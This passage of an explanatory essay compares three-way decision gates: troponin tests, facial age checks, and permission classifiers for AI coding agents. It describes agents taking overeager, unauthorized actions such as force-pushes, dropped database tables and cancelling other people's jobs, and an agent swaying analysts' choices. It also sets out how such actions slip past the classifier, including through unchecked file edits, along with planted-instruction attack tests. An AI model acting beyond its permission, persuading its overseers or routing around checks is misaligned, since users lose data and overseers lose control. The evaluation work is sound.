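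A larger group comes from *Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients*, which reports results for 2,286 patients who had breathlessness as well as chest discomfort. Its percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Ruled out | Observed | Ruled in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 3 | 105 | 340 | 448 |
| No heart attack | 1,273 | 477 | 88 | 1,838 |

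The false-negative rate is 0.7% and the false-positive rate is 4.8%. Both are low because the algorithm leaves a quarter of the patients undecided and under observation. If the hospital had sent all the observed patients home, it would have missed 108 of 448 heart attacks (24%). If it had ruled them all in, it would have wrongly ruled in 565 of the 1,838 other patients (31%).

About 18% of the observed patients were having a heart attack, compared with 20% of all the patients in the table. After two blood samples, the doctors had learned almost nothing from the algorithm about whether a patient in this group was having one. Thinking longer about the same two readings would probably not have helped much, so the doctors needed new evidence.

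In *The feasibility of the 1-h high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T algorithm*, Ruangsomboon, Mekavuthikul and colleagues (2018) write that patients in the observed group usually have another blood test at three hours. They point out that the one-hour algorithm may have little clinical value if many patients end up in this group, because those patients wait as long as under the older three-hour rule.

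The same cut points also produce different error rates in different patients. *Recent developments in diagnosis and risk stratification of non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*, a review, describes work by Boeddinghaus and colleagues on three age groups. The algorithm's sensitivity was above 99.3% in all three, but its specificity and rule-in accuracy fell with age. Boeddinghaus and colleagues suggest considering slightly higher cut points for older patients. The review also mentions chronic kidney disease and chronic heart failure as confounders, so adjusting for age alone might not be enough.

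### Facial age estimates with a buffer

Shops and websites that must keep out minors can estimate a customer's age from a photograph. A higher estimate means less risk, but the estimates are often wrong by a few years, so these businesses may set the cut point well above the legal age. Under the Challenge-25 rule, they accept anyone who appears 25 or older and ask everyone else for further proof, such as an identity document. The rule has only one cut point because no one is refused on the estimate alone.

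The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software that makes these estimates. The August 2025 update of its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 33 algorithms. The figures below are for photographs taken in immigration offices and a legal age of 18. The figures for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

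| Algorithm | 17-year-olds accepted at 25 | 17-year-olds accepted at 28 | Adults challenged at 25 | Adults challenged at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti (version 003) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Dermalog (version 002) | 15.2% | 4.1% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| HZ AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 cuts false allows by half or more for all four algorithms, but sends about 6 to 9 more adults in every 100 to a document check. If a shop using Regula's algorithm saw 1,000 17-year-olds and 10,000 adults, the change would stop 19 more of the 17-year-olds from passing unchecked and ask 640 more adults for a document. That is about 34 extra adults checked for each additional minor stopped.

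Widening the buffer further has diminishing benefits. Raising Regula's challenge age from 28 to 31 would send another 6.5% of adults to a document check, but NIST's weighted average of the acceptance rates for ages 13 to 17 is 0.1% at both settings.

Most of the challenges to adults come from the buffer, not from estimation errors. Even a perfect algorithm would challenge everyone aged 18 to 24 under Challenge-25. Those 7 ages make up 13.0% of the 54 in NIST's average, slightly more than Regula's figure. A service with many young customers would have a much larger middle group, because Regula's algorithm challenged 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds.

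The buffer sends nearly everyone close to the legal age to a document check, which shows whether they are old enough. It does not make the estimate any better at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm accepted 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 4.0% of 18-year-olds.

A more accurate algorithm allows a narrower buffer. At a challenge age of 22, Regula's weighted acceptance rate for minors is 2.1%, and the gate challenges 6.9% of adults. Dermalog's algorithm needs a challenge age of 28 to lower that rate to 1.4%, and the gate then challenges 21.0% of adults. The two gates offer roughly similar protection, but the second requires a document from about three times as many adults.

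As with troponin, a single cut point produces different error rates for different groups. Under Challenge-25, Regula's algorithm accepted about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 0.3% of 17-year-old boys born there. Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms generally accepted underage girls more often than underage boys, with exceptions for some algorithms and regions. Acceptance rates for minors also rose when photo quality was lower.

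Estimates vary even for one face. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily over several periods between 2001 and 2023. Estimates for consecutive days differed by an average of about one to three years, depending on the algorithm. A minor who can keep retaking the photograph may therefore get past the gate. If each attempt had an independent 6.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 29%. The true figure is probably lower, because some people consistently look older or younger than they are.

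These results come from real photographs, but no shop or website was using the algorithms to admit people. NIST did not test repeated attempts, disguises, cosmetics or the document check, so the results don't show how many minors would get through with somebody else's card. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports additional entries from Yoti and the Swiss company Privately, so the ranking may have changed.

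### The two stages of auto mode

Auto mode, the gate for Anthropic's coding agent that appeared in the first section, sorts actions by type before any model judges them:

- Read-only actions, such as searching files, run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
- All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier built on a language model.

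The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the filter flags an action, the same model evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning. The flagged actions are therefore a middle group, which the gate resolves itself through the slower second check.

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
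|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 benign actions, the filter flags 850 and the slower check releases all but 40. This removes 95% of the false blocks. But the slower check also releases some harmful actions that the filter alone would have blocked.

The arithmetic shows why the slower check cannot make up for the filter's misses. Let m₁ be the share of harmful actions that the filter misses, and m₂ the share of flagged harmful actions that the slower check releases. Then

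total miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

Even if the slower check were perfect, the miss rate would still be 6.6%, because the slower check, like AttriGuard's second check, cannot stop actions that never reach it. The total miss rate is 17%, so the slower check must release about 11% of the overeager actions that do reach it (m₂).

These percentages are rough, and 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of actions, which Anthropic does not explain.

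The slower check also receives the same input as the filter, apart from the final instruction. It reasons for longer but gets no new evidence, whereas the hospital takes a third blood sample. The extra reasoning removed most of the false blocks, which suggests that the filter had often flagged actions that the input already showed to be harmless.

A false block in auto mode does little harm because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Still, at a false-block rate of 0.4% per benign action, about 10% of sessions with 26 benign actions would contain at least one false block. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, has had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026, though some of those blocks were presumably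 correct.

### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then try a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the user's request as permission for the force-push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

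A more accurate danger score would not catch these actions, since the classifier had already identified the danger. In an experiment, Anthropic removed the user's messages from the classifier's input and kept only the agent's commands. This version missed fewer harmful actions than any other, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The gate needs the user's messages, and it also has to determine how far the user's permission extends.

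The opposite mistake also occurs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database but also dropped three of its tables. The user had consented to both commands, but the danger was hidden inside the programs they ran. The damage became visible only in a report of what each command had changed.

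Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. It now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Anthropic also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. The gate no longer has to judge whether the user consented to those actions.

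These changes seem to have helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

In another test, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89%), far more than people did when shown the same commands. The commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to what the user wanted, so this result mostly measures whether auto mode recognizes danger. Neither figure replaces the 17%, which came from actions that real agents had tried to take on a user's behalf.

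Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### An outside stress test

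Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts that asked an agent to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each environment contained targets the user had authorized and similar ones the user had not. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when jobs with nearly the same name belonged to other tickets or other people.

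The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Fixed rules determined which targets each prompt authorized, and a language model compared every action with those targets. A person checked 50 of the model's labels and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unauthorized actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
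| Delete branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All tasks | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81.0%. In 51 of those cases, the classifier never received the action. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check. The agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to avoid the classifier. The exemption for file edits is based on the assumption that a mistake in a file is easy to reverse, which may not be true when the file controls a running system.

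The classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it did receive. It blocked 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones, so overall a block was no sign that an action was unauthorized. The results differed by task, however. For cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorized actions and 11% of authorized ones. For deleting branches, it let through 17 of 22 unauthorized actions, although Anthropic uses a branch deletion as an example of what auto mode would block.

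Auto mode blocked both authorized and unauthorized actions more often when the stakes were higher. When the targets were in a high-impact environment, such as a production queue, it blocked 25% of unauthorized actions and 35% of authorized ones, compared with 12% and 9% in a low-impact environment. A gate that responded mainly to danger would behave like this, because greater danger raises the chance of a block whether or not the user has given permission. This fits Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier has more trouble with consent than with danger. The counts are small and the mix of tasks differed, so the pattern is only suggestive.

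Ji and colleagues' 81.0% false-negative rate and Anthropic's 17% can both be correct because the rate depends on which harmful actions are in the sample. Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues' stress test placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side in every test. If a tenth of a company's overeager actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, auto mode would miss about 23% of them, rising to 49% if half resembled the stress test.

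Anthropic's sampling may also help explain the difference, because the sample included only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. An edit to a list of jobs might go unnoticed and never be counted. Ji and colleagues, however, attribute the difference to workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 29.7% without any gate. Most of the gain came from restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Ji and colleagues tested only one agent model, and they ran their tests by April 2026, before the changes that Anthropic described in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. More people now use it without choosing it, so the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues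 studied matter more.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Actions within these limits run without review. When Codex needs to go beyond them, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or denies the request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

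| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person. Auto-review reduced this to three, but nobody reports how many of its 713 approvals and seven denials were wrong. In OpenAI's comparison, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. That figure is a good measure of convenience, but it measures accuracy only if the users' approvals were correct.

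OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The denial rate for planted instructions fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Some of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

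Auto-review has a gap similar to auto mode's exemption for file edits. An agent can do damage inside the sandbox through actions that never reach the reviewer. Unlike that exemption, though, the sandbox limits how far the damage can spread.

In a comparison of the two gates commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The gates do not explain most of this difference, because without them the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review thus stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

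### The bands side by side

| Gate | Passed at once | Middle group | Stopped | Harmful cases allowed | Legitimate cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin, breathless patients | 56% | 26% | 19% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Troponin, newer test | 54% | 29% | 17% | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| Regula, Challenge-25 | 87% of adults | 13% of adults | None | 2.4% of 17-year-olds | None |
| Auto mode | 91.5% of benign actions | 8.5% of benign actions | 0.4% of benign actions | 17% of real overeager actions | 0.4% |
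| Auto-review | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0.07% | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions | Not published |

The coding gates use rules and reasoning models, not a numeric score with cut points that an operator could move. Their results show which errors remain when a gate does not have to reduce everything to one number, but not how well a single risk score would work for agents or where its cut points should go. Auto mode's classifier works from the user's own words and still often misjudges what they permit, so replacing a score with a model that reads the request is not enough to solve the problem.

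The gates with the lowest rates of false allows send the largest shares of cases to the middle group, where they collect new evidence. But their figures also include fewer kinds of mistake. Auto mode's 17% includes the mistakes of its slower check, whereas the 0.7% for breathless patients covers only those the algorithm ruled out and omits mistakes made during observation. If doctors mistakenly sent home 5% of the 105 observed patients who were having heart attacks, they would miss about five, compared with the three the algorithm missed.

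## Does sending the middle cases to people solve the problem?

Sending the middle cases to people is worthwhile only if the reviewers catch most of the harmful ones. The running example assumed they catch all of them. With cut points at 1.00 and 3.99, its gate escalates about 16,500 of 100,000 cases, 818 of them harmful, and its total cost is 32,400. Each harmful case that a reviewer approves becomes a false allow and adds 100 to that total.

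### How good the reviewers must be

Let q be the share of escalated harmful cases that reviewers catch, and suppose that they never refuse a legitimate one. The total cost is then

32,400 + 81,800 × (1 − q).

The best two-way gate costs 59,900 and needs no reviewers. With these cut points, sending the middle cases to reviewers costs the same if q, the share of bad cases they catch, is about 66%, and more if q is lower. If reviewers also refuse 3% of the legitimate cases, the cost of using them rises by about 2,400 and the break-even q rises to about 69%.

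At a catch rate of 13.6%, which comes from an experiment described below, the total cost is about 103,000, compared with 100,000 for allowing every case. The operator would pay for 16,500 reviews that stop only 111 harmful cases.

These totals use the cut points that are best for a perfect reviewer. An operator who knows q can do better by moving them. In the earlier notation, a is the loss from a false allow, b from a false block and r from a review. Escalating a case with posterior probability p then has an expected loss of r + a(1 − q)p. This is lower than the expected loss from allowing when p is above r/(aq), and lower than that from blocking when p is below (b − r)/(b + a(1 − q)). As reviewers get worse, the lower cut point rises and the upper one falls, so the review band narrows from both sides.

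| Harmful cases caught in review | Cost with cut points at 1.00 and 3.99 | Best cut points for these reviewers | Cost with the best cut points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,400 | 1.00 and 3.99 | 32,400 |
| 80% | 48,800 | 1.11 and 2.47 | 44,900 |
| 50% | 73,300 | 1.35 and 2.02 | 55,900 |
| 13.6% | 103,100 | 1.80, with no review band | 59,900 |

The upper cut point moves the most. If reviewers catch half of the harmful cases, the gate should block anything with a posterior above about 7%, because reviewers would miss too many of the harmful cases in that range. The band disappears when q falls below r(a + b)/(ab), which is 21% at these costs, so reviewers who catch 13.6% are not worth using at any pair of cut points.

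### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The 13.6% comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran either way.

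The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Human testers added very little to the classifier here. Blocking every command that either the tester or auto mode objected to would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it blocked, so they did worse where a second opinion would have been most useful.

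Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as by working faster. Even the early rate of 17% is below the 21% at which review becomes worthwhile in the running example.

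In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. In the running example, 95% of the escalated cases are legitimate, so a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, so they clearly can refuse. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command. But people may also reject a plan because it is poor work, and poor plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands.

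A gate that escalates too often can end up with no reviewer, because some users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written at least one rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allow every command that begins with "python".

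The tester study has several limits. Anthropic commissioned it to evaluate its own product. The testers had little to lose if a command destroyed an artificial codebase, and developers are presumably more careful with their own files. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so readers can't calculate their false-block rate. The planted commands were also blatant, unlike the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used.

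No other team seems to have repeated the experiment. Willison finds it believable that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and it conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. The study measures what people do when prompts keep interrupting other work, which is a poor guide to what a trained reviewer with enough time can do.

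### Rare targets

Trained reviewers with a single job also miss harmful cases when those cases are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues, who first studied it in visual search, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

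*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It also cites rates of 40% or more for untrained people when 10% of trials or fewer contain a target. These are the worst results in each group, and the rarity of targets is only one possible cause.

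The break-even point of 66% lies inside this range. If reviewers in the running example missed 30% of harmful cases, the total cost would be about 56,900, slightly less than with the best two-way gate. If they missed 40%, it would be about 65,100, which is more. The gate raises the share of harmful cases from 1% of all traffic to 5% of the review queue. But 5% is still low, and searching an image is different from reading a command or a payment record, so the laboratory rates are only a rough guide.

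People's tendency to miss rare targets is difficult to fix. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. An operator could imitate this by giving reviewers practice sessions with many known harmful cases, but would probably get more false blocks too.

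Other experiments suggest different causes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes work in which Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting people correct their last response, which suggests that some misses are hasty key presses. The paper's own experiments improved detection of rare targets by offering unequal rewards. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. An undo button for approvals would help with hasty responses, but not with a reviewer who never noticed the danger.

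### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

Other reviewers have done much better. Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. If a child's predicted risk of entering foster care scores 18 or higher, workers need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

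Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a software fault had been feeding wrong values into the score, often zeros in place of facts about a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the score workers had seen with the one they should have seen. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, all of which workers were free to investigate or close.

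The workers did use the score. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk reports before the launch and 71% afterwards. But they often departed from the score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They also investigated 66% of the reports for which the system displayed the strictest recommendation, but only 57% of those for which it displayed that recommendation by mistake.

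Investigators' later findings mostly agree with these choices. Among investigations with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case after more than half of those in which the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

A three-way gate would have lost some of this benefit. Workers investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the reports whose correct scores were that low. If a gate had automatically closed every report with a low displayed score, workers would never have seen these cases.

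The workers had several advantages over the testers. They could listen to the caller's account and look up the correct records in the county's database, and they had made these decisions before the score existed. Around 45% of reports were investigated, so reports that needed an investigation were also not rare.

The study is limited because the fault was an accident rather than a controlled experiment, and most of the errors in the score were small. Correcting a wrong input is also easier than correcting a model that has the right inputs but weighs them badly. The same agency decides whether to open a case, so an opened case doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

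Later work on the same tool could not settle whether workers or the score was more accurate. In their first analysis, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues found that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for workers who used it. The county then supplied corrected data and different rules for which reports to exclude. With these changes, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for the workers, and no longer concludes that either was more accurate.

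The new data still showed a smaller racial gap when workers used the score than when the score alone decided. The score alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers with the score investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Stapleton and colleagues also argue that workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so the tool's measure of accuracy is a poor test of their work.

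The best evidence that people and a score can work well together comes from a randomized trial (N = 4,681) in another child-protection agency. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, gave teams of about five workers access to a similar score for randomly chosen families. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, though the agency investigated the same share of families in both groups.

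Teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help, while the score predicted only how much risk a child faced. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score drew attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in a family. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including some where workers had expressed doubt, which supports sending doubtful cases to people.

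The trial compared people who had a score with people who didn't. It had no group in which the score decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate that people with the score would do better than full automation.

Reviewers probably add less when they rely on the system under review to understand a case. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers had told each agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random, on each of four methodological questions.

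The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they had already stated a different preference, they switched in 60% of cases. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, but people this easy to persuade would be a weak check on an agent that is wrong. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier so the agent cannot argue for a bad action.

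### Which cases should go to a person?

The results differ so much between tasks that a single catch rate for people is of little use. A gate should escalate a case when a person is likely to handle it better, by enough to justify the review. A score in the middle of the scale shows that the model is unsure, but not whether a person would do better.

Research on the reject option usually leaves out how well the reviewer would handle a particular case. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues, for instance, uses the same penalty for every rejection. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced *learning to defer*, in which the decision to pass on a case also depends on how accurate or biased the person who receives it is likely to be.

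Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a model. A classifier with the outputs "legitimate" and "harmful" gets a third output, "defer". Each training example needs the true class and the decision that a person made. Training rewards the model for a high probability on the true class and, if the person was right, for a high probability on "defer" as well. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the result defers when

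P(person is right | case) > max(p, 1 − p),

where p is again the posterior probability of harm. The right-hand side is the chance that the model's own best answer is correct. This version treats all errors as equally costly and reviews as free, but the same comparison works with expected costs.

Suppose two actions by a coding agent each have a 10% probability of harm, with the earlier costs of 100, 5 and 1. One deletes old branches, and the user reviewing it knows which ones colleagues still need. The other runs a script, and any damage would come from a program the script calls, but the reviewer sees only the script's name. Reviewers catch 95% of harmful cases of the first kind and 20% of the second, and never refuse a legitimate action.

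| Action | Allow | Block | Escalate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting branches | 10.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Escalate |
| Running the script | 10.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | Block |

A gate that uses only the score must treat both actions alike. Escalating both gives a total loss of 10.5 and blocking both gives 9.0, while choosing separately for each action gives 6.0. A more accurate score would not help, because 10% is already the correct probability for each.

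Learning to defer needs data that most gates don't collect. An operator sees human decisions only for the cases that the gate escalates, so it has to send reviewers some of the other cases to find out how people would handle them. Reviewers' judgment can also get worse during a session, so a model trained on decisions from the start would overestimate how well a reviewer decides after answering 50 prompts.

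### When there are more cases than reviewers

Most organizations also have a fixed number of reviewers. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) extended learning to defer to this problem in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their method estimates how likely each reviewer is to make each kind of error on a case, then assigns cases to minimize the expected cost without exceeding anyone's workload. They tested it on fraud detection with simulated analysts.

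In the running example with perfect reviewers, a review reduces expected loss the most where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss, at a score of 1.80 and a posterior probability of harm of only 4.8%. An operator with few reviewers should therefore send them cases near that score rather than cases with a 50% probability of harm. With more reviewers, the operator can widen the band in both directions.

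| Reviews available per 100,000 cases | Best cut points | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 59,900 |
| 5,000 | 1.66 and 2.81 | 42,800 |
| 16,500 or more | 1.00 and 3.99 | 32,400 |

The first 5,000 reviews reduce the total cost by about 17,100, and the next 11,500 reduce it by only about 10,400. Limiting the number of reviews has the same effect on the cut points as raising the cost of each review. With a limit of 5,000, the cut points are the same as if each review cost about 3.6 instead of 1.

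Suppose the operator ignores the limit and keeps the cut points at 1.00 and 3.99, but can review only 5,000 of the 16,500 escalated cases, chosen without regard to their scores. The total cost is about 75,600 if the gate blocks the other 11,500 when time runs out, as AEGIS does, and about 77,900 if it lets them through. Both totals are higher than the total with no reviewers and a single cut point at 1.80.

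Child-protection agencies already work within such a limit. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny County investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it was already investigating as many as its resources allowed. The score led the county to investigate more high-risk reports and fewer low- and moderate-risk ones.

A person who approves an agent's actions may run out of attention before they run out of time. If catch rates fall with every additional prompt, as the tester study suggests, widening the review band also makes people worse at the cases they were already reviewing. The best band is then narrower than the calculation that assumes perfect reviewers implies, even when someone is available to answer every prompt.

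## What works better than two cut points on one score?

Changes to the gate itself can reduce the reviewers' work. Each change fixes a different kind of failure, so an operator has to know why the gate makes mistakes before choosing one.

### A second model for uncertain cases

In a *cascade*, a cheap model scores every case and passes the uncertain ones to a slower, more expensive model. The aim is to reduce the overlap in the middle of the scale without paying for the expensive model every time. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade at Google DeepMind that detects requests for help with cyberattacks:

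1. A probe scores each prompt from activations that the Gemini model produces anyway.
2. Scores below a lower cut point count as harmless, and scores above an upper one count as attacks.
3. For scores in between, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, processes the prompt and decides.

The main measure is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe alone has an error of 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. Passing about 8% of prompts from the probe to Flash brings the error below that of either model alone, and a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures may come from different cut points, or the cascade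 may mostly pass on short prompts. The error bars are wide, so the advantage over Flash is uncertain.

The error rises again when a cascade passes more prompts to Flash than the best cascade does, because Flash makes some mistakes that the probe avoids. Both missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, but Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 6.7% for the probe.

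A second stage reduces overlap only if its mistakes differ from the first stage's. In the running example, a second, independent score halves the overlap from 32% to 16%. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.8 within each class, perhaps because the same features cause errors in both models, the overlap would fall only to 29%.

Many cascades are therefore no more accurate than the better of their two models. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports one set of cascades in which this was true of most. In one, the first model was right 73.2% of the time and the second 68.0%, so the chosen cut points sent only 1% of cases to the second model. In another, the first model was right only 36.6% of the time, and the cascade sent 99% of cases to the second.

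The idea behind learning to defer also applies when the second judge is a model instead of a person. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained an extra probe to predict how much more probability the expensive model would give the correct answer than the cheap model would.

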